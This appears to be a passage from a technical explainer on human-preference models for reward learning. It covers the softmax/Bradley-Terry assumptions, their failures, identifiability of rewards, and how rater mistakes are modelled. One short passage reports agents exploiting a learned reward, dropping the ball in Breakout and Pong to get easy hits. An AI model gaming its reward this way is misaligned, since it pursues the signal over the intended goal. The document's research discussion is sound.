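| Only the difference between the numbers matters | A lead of 1 is easy to see between poor clips but not between excellent ones |
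| The noise is the same for every pair | Equal gaps give 97% agreement on similar clips and 73% on unlike ones |
| Errors vanish as the gap grows | Raters still get a few per cent of the easiest comparisons wrong |

Nobody observes the numbers the formula assigns to clips, so some of its failures are hard to detect. If raters are worse at telling excellent clips apart, the reward network can give those clips closer numbers, and the formula will still fit. The network is more constrained when a clip's number must be the sum of rewards that also appear in other clips.

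Christiano and colleagues dropped the premise that errors vanish as the difference in reward between clips grows, and assumed instead that raters have a constant chance of making a mistake. Other researchers question only which quantity the model should compare. Knox and colleagues propose replacing partial return with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of optimal decisions. They still put the regrets of the two clips through the same logistic function, and they list this among their assumptions.

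### What two answers imply about a third

Together, the premises make a prediction that does not require knowing any rewards. The log-odds for A over C are $R_A - R_C$, which equals $(R_A - R_B) + (R_B - R_C)$. The log-odds for A over B and for B over C must therefore add up to the log-odds for A over C, which means the odds multiply. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for each pair. The model then predicts that they prefer A to C with odds of about 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time.

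Bower describes a test of this by P. T. Young, in which rats chose sugar over wheat 55% of the time and wheat over casein, a milk protein, 70% of the time. Multiplying the odds predicts that they should choose sugar over casein 74% of the time, and they did so 73.8% of the time. The match is close, but Thurstone's normal noise predicts 74.2%, so the experiment supports the idea of a single scale but doesn't show which curve is right. Rats can also rank these three foods by a single quality, palatability, so one would expect a single scale to work here.

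The softmax also rules out cycles in majority preferences. If most answers favour A over B and most favour B over C, then most must favour A over C, by at least as large a margin as in either of the other two pairs. Individual answers can still form a cycle by chance. A rater who follows the softmax perfectly and answers each pair once produces a cycle 13% of the time for three clips spaced one unit apart, and 25% of the time for three equally good clips. Because the odds around the cycle multiply to 1, "A over B, B over C, C over A" should turn up as often as its reverse. A dataset in which one direction clearly dominates would be evidence against the softmax, but a scattering of cycles in both directions would not.

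### Similar clips

The premise of equal noise becomes implausible when some pairs of clips are more alike than others. Two clips of a hopping robot might be identical until the last few frames, when the robot lands cleanly in one and stumbles slightly in the other. Nearly every rater will pick the clean landing. If a third clip shows a backflip that raters value, on average, exactly as much as the stumbling hop, the gap in reward is the same, so the softmax gives the clean landing the same probability of being chosen over either clip. But raters will disagree much more in the backflip comparison if they differ about how much they like backflips, or waver about it.

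Thurstone's framework explains why. The two hops are mostly the same, so a rater's passing mood about hopping raises or lowers both impressions and cancels in the comparison. If the noise in the two impressions has a correlation $\rho$, the spread of their difference shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With normal noise, a gap that gives a 73% chance of choosing the better clip when the impressions are independent gives 97% when the correlation is 0.9. The Gumbel derivation assumes zero correlation for every pair.

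Suppose that raters prefer the clean landing to the stumble 97% of the time and to the backflip 73% of the time, and split evenly between the stumble and the backflip. No set of rewards can reproduce these answers. With equal numbers of answers about each pair, the best-fitting softmax predicts that the clean landing beats the stumble 88% of the time and the backflip 83% of the time, and that the backflip beats the stumble 60% of the time. The network has learned to reward the backflip more than the stumble, although the raters were indifferent, because the stumble lost so heavily to a clip that resembles it.

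These percentages are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and the size of the effect for real raters would depend on which clips they see. Near-duplicate pairs would be rare among clips cut at random from a varied run, but common once an agent has settled into one way of moving.

One response is to let $\beta$ vary. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a single fixed value treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. Working with written answers instead of videos, they have a language model estimate the probability that each preference reflects a cognitive bias, and they lower $\beta$ for that comparison as the probability rises. They report that the resulting models choose biased answers less often. However, they built the preference data themselves, with the biased answer winning three times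 out of four by default, so the result may not carry over to the mixture of errors that real raters make. Lowering $\beta$ also only reduces the influence of a suspect answer and can't recover what the person would have said without the bias.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, go further and give every feature of the behaviour its own $\beta$ in every comparison. For example, a robot carrying coffee might ask a person to concentrate on how close the cup comes to them. The model then sets $\beta$ to zero for the distance to a laptop, so that feature has no effect on the predicted answer. They point out that the Bradley-Terry model typically assumes that people respond only to which option has the higher reward, and has no explicit account of attention.

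### Several criteria

Cycles can arise even without noise, when people weigh more than one thing. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published experiments in which people chose between gambles that traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Some participants ignored the small difference in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles in the series and took the larger prize. The same participants chose the safer gamble when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference was too large to ignore. Their preferences formed a cycle consistently over repeated trials.

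Raters can easily end up with a rule of this kind. For example, the 2017 instructions for the one-legged hopper made height a tiebreaker for distance. Suppose a rater can't see a 2 cm difference in distance but can see a 4 cm difference.

| Clip | Distance to the right | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| B | 12 cm | 25 cm |
| C | 14 cm | 20 cm |

A and B seem to travel equally far, so the rater prefers A for its height. The rater prefers B to C for the same reason. But C has visibly travelled farther than A, so the rater prefers C to A. The answers form a cycle every time, even though the rater has followed the instructions as well as human eyesight allows.

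With one answer for each pair, the loss is lowest when all three clips have the same partial return and every predicted probability is one half. The reward network learns nothing about distance or height from these three answers, even though the rater cares about both. It would still learn that distance matters from other comparisons with larger differences in distance. The effect on the learned reward therefore depends on how many pairs have differences near the limit of what the rater can see, and choosing pairs on which the networks disagree might well produce more of them.

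### Duplicated options

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom applies only when there are at least three options. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu imagined someone choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. If all three are equally attractive, the softmax gives each a one-third chance of being chosen. Adding the second Beethoven recording therefore lowers the probability of choosing Debussy from a half to a third, although a person who wants to hear Debussy has no reason to change their mind. Yellott's café example avoids this problem only because every drink gets the same number of copies.

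Bobu and colleagues tested this by asking 80 people recruited online to pick a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. A bad path through the obstacle served as an attention check, which 77 people passed. One group could go round the left or the right by equally short paths, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group had two more equally short paths on the right. Given the first group's choices, the softmax predicts that only 23% of the second group should go left, but 41% did.

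Their own model, which divides the exponentiated reward of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are, predicted 47.5%. It fit the data better, but the sample was small (41% is about 15 of 37 people). The statistical test also treated the softmax prediction of 23% as exact, although it depends on the choices of the 40 people in the first group. If 60% of people really preferred the left path in a straight choice, which a sample of this size can't rule out, the prediction would have been 33%.

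This problem can't arise when a rater sees only two clips, because there is no third option to duplicate. It can arise when a system asks people to pick the best of several clips, and especially when it learns from demonstrations, since a demonstration is in effect a choice from all the movements the person could have made. Bobu and colleagues found in simulations that a system using the softmax learns too little from a demonstration with many close alternatives and too much from one with few. The problems with similar pairs and with cycles still fully affect two-clip comparisons.

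### When a wrong model is good enough

The softmax is popular largely because it is easy to compute and differentiate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also collects more principled defences. Among all the choice patterns that match certain observed features of someone's behaviour, the softmax has the maximum entropy, which means that it assumes the least beyond those features. It also describes an agent that settles for a choice that is probably good because finding the best one takes effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* nevertheless argues for richer models of bounded rationality. It suggests random utility models as an alternative, though their predictions differ from the softmax's only if the noise is not independent Gumbel noise.

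The softmax can still rank clips correctly with the wrong curve if every clip is compared with every other clip equally often and each has its own freely adjustable number. At the lowest loss, each clip's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number, so the softmax ranks the clips by how often they won. If raters have normal noise, or any other noise that depends only on the gap in the same way for every pair, better clips win more often, and with enough answers the order is right, though the spacing is wrong. When a reward network is used to choose the comparisons, pairs are not compared equally often and the clips' numbers cannot be adjusted independently. Even in a balanced set of comparisons, the stumbling hop ended up below the backflip.

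Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much an error in the model of a person distorts the reward learned from that person's demonstrations. They first showed that, for any task with continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, but from whom the learner infers a badly wrong reward. This person's action probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions the learner happened to observe, which is hard to imagine in a real person.

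Under a further condition they proved a reassuring result:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person} \,\Vert\, \text{model})\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Reducing this divergence lowers the bound on the error proportionally. The bound assumes that the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature at least $c$. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer chocolate to vanilla, raising it further must never switch them back.

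In the experiments, the error in the inferred reward did shrink as the model of human behavior became more accurate. The experiments used simulated people who underestimate chance or think only of the near future, as well as landings in the game Lunar Lander by ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these players, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

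The theorem doesn't transfer directly to clips. For a single comparison under the softmax, the curvature with respect to the gap is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 for evenly matched clips but only 0.007 at a gap of 5. If a similar bound held, it would be almost 40 times looser at the larger gap. Deep reward networks also generally don't satisfy the concavity condition. Hong and colleagues bound only the error in the reward, not in the resulting behaviour, because an unfamiliar environment can turn a small reward error into a large loss.

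A person may also still be working out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that the softmax with a fixed $\beta$ describes someone who fails to optimise, not someone who is learning to. They show that an observer who sees only the learner's actions, and knows only that the learner's average shortfall goes to zero, can work out which action is best, but no method can guarantee good estimates of how much better it is. If the learner follows a softmax over estimates that converge to the truth, the observer can recover this difference as well. Estimates of the difference therefore rely on an assumption about the form of people's errors.

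The softmax model becomes dangerous when people's biases are large and systematic. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and inferred their rewards from their behavior. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. When the learner treated a biased person as Boltzmann rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the evidence and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never consider the larger one farther off. The learner infers that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

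The learner did not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias was enough, even with the wrong strength. For short-sighted people, even the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness worked better than the softmax. A bias can also help if the learner knows about it. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all of them, which revealed almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on the reward, and a learner that knew the planning horizon removed about half of its initial uncertainty.

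## Which reward functions the answers can single out

Suppose that raters follow the softmax model exactly and answer an unlimited number of comparisons. The reward network can then match the true probability for every pair of clips. But several reward functions may produce the same probabilities, and more answers would not help to choose between them. This matters only if those reward functions would make the agent behave differently.

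Knox and colleagues turn this into a definition. Raters compare every possible pair of clips of $n$ steps infinitely often, and a preference model generates their answers from the true reward function $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$. A learner then looks for the reward function $\hat r$ and discount factor $\hat\gamma$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss on those answers, using the same preference model. The model is *identifiable* if every best fit has the same set of optimal policies as the truth,

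$$\Pi^*(\hat r, \hat\gamma) = \Pi^*(r, \gamma)$$

for every task, every true reward function and every clip length. A single counterexample is therefore enough to show that a model is not identifiable. The definition concerns only the information in the answers, and a real learning algorithm could still fail to extract it.

### The zero point

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward does not change the model's predicted preferences between equally long clips, so comparisons of such clips cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

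Whether adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes the ranking of policies depends on how episodes end. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. If every episode has $T$ steps, the constant adds $cT$ to every return, so the ranking doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same in a task that never ends. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 1 per step adds 100 to every return, whatever the agent does.

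Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent can influence the length of the episode. For example, suppose a robot on a grid gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches a goal, where the episode ends. Its best policy is to take the shortest route. If 2 is added to every reward, the robot earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal, although the preference probabilities for equally long clips stay the same.

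A shift downwards can be just as damaging. In a delivery game that Knox and colleagues built for their experiments, a van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. The van loses 1 on every other step. Suppose the destination is 20 steps away and a sheep is next to the van. Driving to the destination is worth 50 − 19 = 31, and hitting the sheep is worth −50. If every reward drops by 5, driving to the destination is worth −69 and hitting the sheep is worth −55, so hitting the sheep becomes the better choice.

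Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in grid worlds where episodes could end early. With both human and synthetic answers, the partial-return model performed very poorly unless they added a workaround.

Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to a mean of zero, but this does not recover the true zero point. Any step better than the average would earn a positive reward. If an agent could end the task but could also keep taking such steps, it would have a reason to put off ending the task, even if each step's true reward was negative.

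### Why the 2017 episodes had a fixed length

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all episodes of variable length. The standard versions of their robot tasks end the episode when, for example, the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues let the episode continue and added a penalty for such states to the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they didn't tell the agent when it lost a life or the game ended. The game still restarted, but the agent treated play as one continuous episode. For the synthetic raters, they replaced the end of a game with a penalty in every game except Pong.

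Their reason is that episode endings reveal information about the task. If falling over ends the episode, an agent will learn to stay upright even when the reward network has learned nothing and assigns 1 to every moment, because longer episodes earn more reward. An experimenter might then wrongly credit the raters with teaching it to balance.

The partial-return model does badly without fixed-length episodes, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this also partly explains why such episodes are common in the field. The two reasons are closely related, since the unknown constant determines whether a robot learns to prolong an episode or end it early. If the useless network assigned −1 to every moment instead, the same robot would learn to fall over at once.

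### Clips of different lengths, and complete runs

Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the zero point. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unaffected. They prove that softmax answers about clips of every length determine the reward for every possible step in the task, assuming that the learner knows the discount factor and that the task has finitely many situations.

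The proof compares a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose partial return is zero. The log-odds of preferring the one-step clip are $\beta$ times its reward, so dividing them by $\beta$ gives the reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore reach a more favourable conclusion about the softmax than Knox and colleagues, who allow only clips of equal length. A real rater probably couldn't say whether a second of video is better than no video. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens in general when clips have a minimum or maximum length.

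They also consider raters who compare complete, endless runs that begin in the task's starting situations. Apart from rewards for steps that can never occur, the answers then leave open exactly one kind of change, a form of *potential shaping*. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every situation $s$, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

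Potential shaping adds a situation's potential to the reward when the agent enters it and subtracts that potential when the agent leaves. Over an endless run, these terms all cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negative of the starting situation's potential. If all starting situations have the same potential, every return changes by the same amount, so comparing complete runs cannot reveal the shaping. The shaping is harmless because it never changes which policies are optimal, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Comparing short clips can reveal it, because the terms at the two ends of a clip do not generally cancel.

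In a task that never ends, a constant shift is a case of potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a potential of −100 in every situation adds 1 to every reward. If the task can end, the potential has to be zero once the episode is over, so the same potential adds 1 to each ordinary step and 100 to the last one. That 100 exactly makes up for the reward the agent gives up by finishing. A constant shift adds only 1 to the last step, so it can reverse the goal.

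### Sizes inferred from mistakes

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies every return by that number. Changing the relative sizes of rewards can change which policy is best, and fitting the softmax model estimates those sizes largely from how often raters choose the worse clip.

Knox and colleagues show that when raters never make mistakes, their answers may not determine the best action. For example, suppose an agent can play safe and receive 0, or gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. With a prize of 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. With a prize of 9, it is worth −0.5, so the agent should play safe. Each clip shows one step: a win, a loss or the safe choice. A rater who never makes a mistake prefers the win to the safe choice and the safe choice to the loss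 with either prize, so the answers are identical even though the best action differs.

This example proves one of their theorems: a model in which people always prefer the clip with the higher partial return, and choose each clip half the time when the partial returns are equal, is not identifiable in at least one task. Fitting a softmax to these error-free answers would not help. If the learner starts with three equal rewards that it can adjust independently, and sees each pair equally often, training raises the reward for winning exactly as fast as it lowers the reward for losing, so the gamble is always worth the same as the safe choice.

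The table shows how often a rater who makes mistakes as the softmax predicts prefers the safe choice to the win. The last column gives the approximate number of answers about this pair that a learner who knows $\beta$ needs to tell a prize of 11 from a prize of 9, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

| $\beta$ | Mistakes, prize of 11 | Mistakes, prize of 9 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
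| 1 | 0.0017% | 0.012% | 63,000 |
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 28.9% | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 47.3% | 47.8% | 110,000 |

At $\beta = 1$, both kinds of mistake are so rare that the learner has to wait a long time to see any. At $\beta = 0.01$, the answers are nearly random. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rater prefers the win 75.0% of the time in one case and 71.1% in the other, and the learner can detect this difference fairly quickly. If the learner doesn't know $\beta$, it can compare how often the rater makes mistakes about the win with how often the rater wrongly prefers the loss to the safe choice. At $\beta = 0.1$ the second rate is 26.9%, so the gamble is worth taking if mistakes about the win are rarer than that.

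The rare mistakes at $\beta = 1$ are also unreliable evidence. If raters answered at random 1% of the time, their random answers would cause mistakes in 0.5% of comparisons, at least 40 times as many as the softmax predicts for either prize. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same random answers would have little effect, lowering the two preference probabilities from 0.750 and 0.711 to 0.748 and 0.709.

So noisy answers can carry more information than perfect ones, as Skalse and colleagues also point out. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and would not hold for many other forms. For example, if a rater picked the better clip 75% of the time no matter how much better it was, the answers would reveal only the order of the clips. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable for an algorithm to depend on people making mistakes in such a specific way.

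How much the exact form of the noise matters depends on the decision. For a gamble at even odds, the learner only has to know whether the win or the loss is farther from the safe choice, and it can tell this from the answers as long as the rater makes fewer mistakes at larger gaps. But suppose the chance of winning is one third, so that the prize has to exceed 20 to make up for a loss of 10. Suppose also that the true prize is 19.5 and that the rater's noise follows a normal curve, with the same 26.9% of mistakes between the safe choice and the loss. A learner that assumes the softmax would estimate the prize at about 20.4 and take a gamble that loses on average, however many answers it had.

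Error-free answers sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards. If a clip with three coins beats a clip with one gem, but a clip with two coins loses to it, the gem must be worth between two and three coins. Skalse and colleagues show that, in every task, the error-free order of all possible clips stays the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. The order always changes if the order of the single-step rewards changes, or if a reward becomes or stops being zero. They also show that whether other changes to the rewards affect the order of the clips depends on the task.

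The problem can also arise without chance. In another construction by Knox and colleagues, an agent can end the episode at once or take a detour that also leads to the end. For example, if ending at once gives a reward of −10, a two-step detour is better when each step gives −4 and worse when each step gives −6. In both cases, an error-free rater comparing one-step clips prefers a step of the detour to the immediate end. The same can happen with clips of any fixed length if the detour is one step longer than the clip.

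In this case, softmax noise would not be enough, because the rater's mistakes would reveal the difference between the two rewards but not their zero point. Suppose the reward is −10 for ending the episode immediately and −4 for each step of a two-step detour. Lowering every reward by 4 changes these to −14 and −8. The choice probabilities for one-step clips stay the same, but the detour's total reward falls from −8 to −16, so the agent should now end the episode immediately.

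### Asking about chances

Even raters who never made mistakes could reveal the relative sizes of rewards if they compared *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For the gamble, the rater could be asked a single question, whether they prefer 0 for certain or an even chance of winning the prize or losing 10. The rater takes the gamble if the prize is 11 and declines if it is 9.

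The learner can measure how much a rater values the prize by varying the odds. A rater who values it at 11 is indifferent when the chance of winning is 10/21, or 47.6%. A rater who values it at 9 is indifferent at 10/19, or 52.6%. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices of this kind in the 1940s to put utility on a numerical scale.

Suppose raters compare lotteries over complete runs from the starting situations and always prefer the one with the higher expected return. Skalse and colleagues show that the answers then determine the reward function up to multiplication by a positive number, potential shaping with the same potential in all starting situations, and changes to the rewards for steps the agent can never reach. None of these changes affects which policies are optimal from the start. Such lotteries are hard to present in practice because an ordinary video shows one outcome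 and not the chances of the others.

### The discount factor

If clips are one step long, the answers also contain no information about the discount factor $\gamma$, because the partial return is a single reward with weight $\gamma^0 = 1$.

The best policy can depend on the discount factor $\gamma$ even when the rater's answers do not. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait 50 steps for a reward of 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later reward is worth 1.82 today, so the agent should wait. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is worth only 0.23, so the agent should take the 1 now. A rater who sees the two rewards as one-step clips prefers the 3 with the same probability in both cases.

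Knox and colleagues point out that the most prominent systems for fine-tuning language models use a clip length of one. An engineer can remove the ambiguity by specifying the discount factor along with the answers. Skalse and colleagues assume it is known. With longer clips, an engineer could infer the discount factor from the answers if the preference model discounted the rewards within each clip. The 2017 formula does not discount them, so those answers could not have determined the agent's discount factor.

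Even then, a single $\gamma$ might not describe a real person. Knox and colleagues cite many psychology and economics studies showing that people generally don't discount by a constant factor per step. A popular alternative is hyperbolic discounting, where value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Knox and colleagues are therefore sceptical of fixing a discount factor below 1 when fitting the reward, though they call their advice speculative.

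### If raters judged decisions instead

Knox and colleagues propose a model that compares clips by regret, the expected reward lost when the decisions in a clip are not optimal. They prove that this model has none of these three problems. Any preference model is identifiable if it gives the clip with lower regret a probability above one half and gives both clips equal probability when their regrets are equal. The theorem applies to error-free raters as well as to softmax noise.

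The proof relies on the fact that a clip has zero regret if every decision in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The clips that raters rank highest are therefore exactly the optimal ones. A reward function that fits all the answers must produce the same ranking, and so the same clips at the top. Those clips show which actions are optimal in each situation, and this determines the optimal policies.

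In the gamble with a prize of 11, such a rater prefers both the win and the loss to the safe choice, because gambling was the right decision however it turned out. With a prize of 9, the rater prefers the safe choice to both. A constant shift that changes which actions are optimal also changes the answers. A different discount factor can change them too, even with one-step clips, because regret depends on what the agent can expect after the clip ends. The result requires raters to ignore luck. Knox and colleagues note that a simpler version of regret, which counts the outcome that actually occurred, has the same weakness as partial return in tasks that involve chance.

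Regret-based answers also lack information that partial-return answers can contain. Skalse and colleagues prove that data derived only from the expected value of each action, as regret is, may provide almost no information about the right behaviour once the odds in the environment change. At even odds, a gamble with a prize of 11 and a loss of 10 has an average value of 0.5, and so does one with a prize of 1 and a loss of 0. The regrets are identical, so no number of regret-based answers could distinguish these two reward functions. If the chance of winning later fell to 10%, the gamble would be worth −7.9 under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second, and an agent that had learned the second when the first was correct would keep gambling. Softmax answers based on partial return would distinguish them, because the rater would judge the win and the loss separately.

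## Mistakes and ties

The softmax model infers the sizes of rewards from how often raters choose the worse clip, so the reasons for wrong choices matter. The model accounts for mistakes in close comparisons. But raters also make mistakes because they look away, forget which clip was which or press the wrong arrow key, and this can happen on any pair, however easy.

### Slips on easy pairs

When two clips differ by 8 units in partial return, the softmax predicts one wrong answer in about 3,000. Suppose a rater lapses on one comparison in ten, meaning that they stop paying attention and answer at random. Half of these answers will be right by luck, so the rater will get 5% of even the easiest comparisons wrong, or 150 in 3,000.

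A reward network trained with the plain softmax can only account for random mistakes by predicting smaller gaps in partial return between clips. If each pair could have its own gap, the best fit to 5% wrong answers would be a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, no matter how much better the better clip really was. If people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the softmax, true gaps of 1, 3 and 6 are fitted as 0.89, 2.28 and 2.90. A clip that is 6 units ahead then looks only slightly better than one that is 3 units ahead, and an agent trained on these rewards would undervalue large successes compared with small ones.

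When the predicted rewards of two clips differ by 5, one mistake in twenty answers is enough to shrink the gap, because a wrong answer has about 150 times the effect of a right one.

### The 10% correction

Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random. The probability of preferring clip A becomes

$$P_e(A \succ B) = 0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$$

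where $P$ is the softmax probability. The result always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the correction so that the network would not overfit to wrong answers.

If two clips differ in partial return by 5 and a rater picks the worse one, the softmax gives this answer a probability of 0.0067, and the corrected formula gives it 0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.05 = 0.056. The correction lowers the loss from 5.01 to −ln 0.056 = 2.88. It also lowers the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in partial return from 0.99 to 0.11.

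| Gap | Loss, softmax | Loss, corrected | Pull, softmax | Pull, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The corrected pull equals the softmax pull multiplied by the probability that the answer was not a lapse. At a gap of 5, lapses account for 0.05 of the 0.056 probability of a wrong answer, so there is an 89% chance that the rater was answering at random, and only 11% of the softmax pull remains. The corrected pull of a wrong answer peaks at 0.63 when the gap is about 1.5 and then falls toward zero, while the plain softmax pull keeps growing with the gap.

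A surprising answer may also mean that the network is wrong, and in that case the correction slows learning. If the network puts the worse clip 5 units ahead and an attentive rater disagrees, the corrected formula still treats the answer as a lapse, so the gap shrinks only a little. The network needs other comparisons to reduce it further.

It is unclear how much the correction contributed in 2017. Christiano and colleagues report that it helped in early experiments, but none of the ablations they list (experiments that each remove one part of the system) removes the correction.

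### Human answers against error-free answers

The synthetic raters of 2017 always picked the clip with the higher true return, so comparing them with people gives a rough idea of how much human error reduces the value of an answer. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. On most tasks, a human answer was between half as useful and equally as useful as a synthetic one. Human answers worked significantly better than synthetic ones for Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus gave the agent less useful guidance.

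On most Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes but do not separate their effects: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the answers on a narrow range of situations. Human answers did better than synthetic ones on the driving game Enduro. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

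A calculation from information theory suggests that mistakes alone could explain a 40% shortfall. If both answers to a question are equally likely beforehand, an error-free answer conveys one bit of information. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, each conveys 0.71 bits on average, and if 10% are, 0.53 bits. Mistakes at these rates would therefore lose 29% to 47% of the information.

Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates in this range, 5% to 10%, when contractors compared clips from Atari games. Their system learned nine games from comparisons and from recordings of an expert player. To measure the effect of mistakes, they had a synthetic rater give wrong answers at various rates. Rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games, so the loss of information may matter less when the system collects as many as 6,800 answers.

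The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which the player rarely scores. Mistakes at the same rates did serious damage there. A likely reason is that most pairs of clips from such a game contain no points, so the synthetic rater calls them ties and the network has to learn everything from the few remaining answers. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, however.

Human answers also produced clearly worse agents than synthetic ones in Breakout and Pong, but for another reason. The rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge the rater penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. These answers reflected a consistent aim, so allowing for lapses would not have helped. The evidence about people is also limited, because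 the graphs of what the networks learned from human answers come from a single run per game.

### What the mistake rate implies about lapses

A random answer is wrong only half the time, so if lapses caused all the mistakes that Ibarz and colleagues observed, raters answered at random on 10% to 20% of comparisons. The 10% in the formula is at the bottom of this range.

But some mistakes happen because the clips are close. Suppose half of all pairs have a gap of 2 and the other half have a very large one. Without lapses, softmax raters choose the worse clip in 12% of the close comparisons, which is 6% overall. With 10% lapses, the overall rate is 10.4%. Both rates are close to the range that Ibarz and colleagues report, so an experimenter cannot infer the lapse rate from the overall mistake rate. To estimate it, the experimenter would have to measure mistakes on pairs so easy that an attentive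 rater would never get them wrong.

Researchers also simulate mistakes by flipping a fixed share of the correct labels. The table shows how often each kind of rater chooses the worse clip.

| Gap | Softmax noise | 10% lapses | 10% flipped labels | Softmax noise and 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 5% | 10% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 5% | 10% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5% | 10% | 5.6% |
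| 8 | 0.03% | 5% | 10% | 5.0% |

Lapses and flips have the same form. If the rater would choose clip A with probability $P$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers is then reversed, the probability becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is the 2017 formula. A 5% flip rate is the same as a 10% lapse rate, and the two cannot be distinguished from two-way answers, however many are collected. A benchmark with 10% flipped labels simulates careless errors at twice the rate the 2017 formula corrects for. At that rate, the formula still underestimates large gaps, though less than the plain softmax does. When 10% of answers are wrong, its best fit is a gap of 2.83, compared with 2.20 for the plain softmax.

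### Synthetic raters with human failings

The benchmark B-Pref, by Lee and colleagues, includes six synthetic raters, five of which each depart from the error-free rater in one way.

| Rater | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | β infinite | Always the clip with the higher true partial return |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Drawn at random with the softmax probability |
| Mistaken | 10% flips | The error-free answer, reversed one time in ten |
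| Skipping | minimum return | Discards the pair if both clips fall below the minimum |
| Tying | minimum difference | Declares a tie if the returns are closer than this |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Error-free, but each step back from the end counts 10% less |

Each of the two thresholds equals a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a stretch as long as the clip, so both rise as the agent improves. The skipping rater therefore discards clips that it would have accepted earlier.

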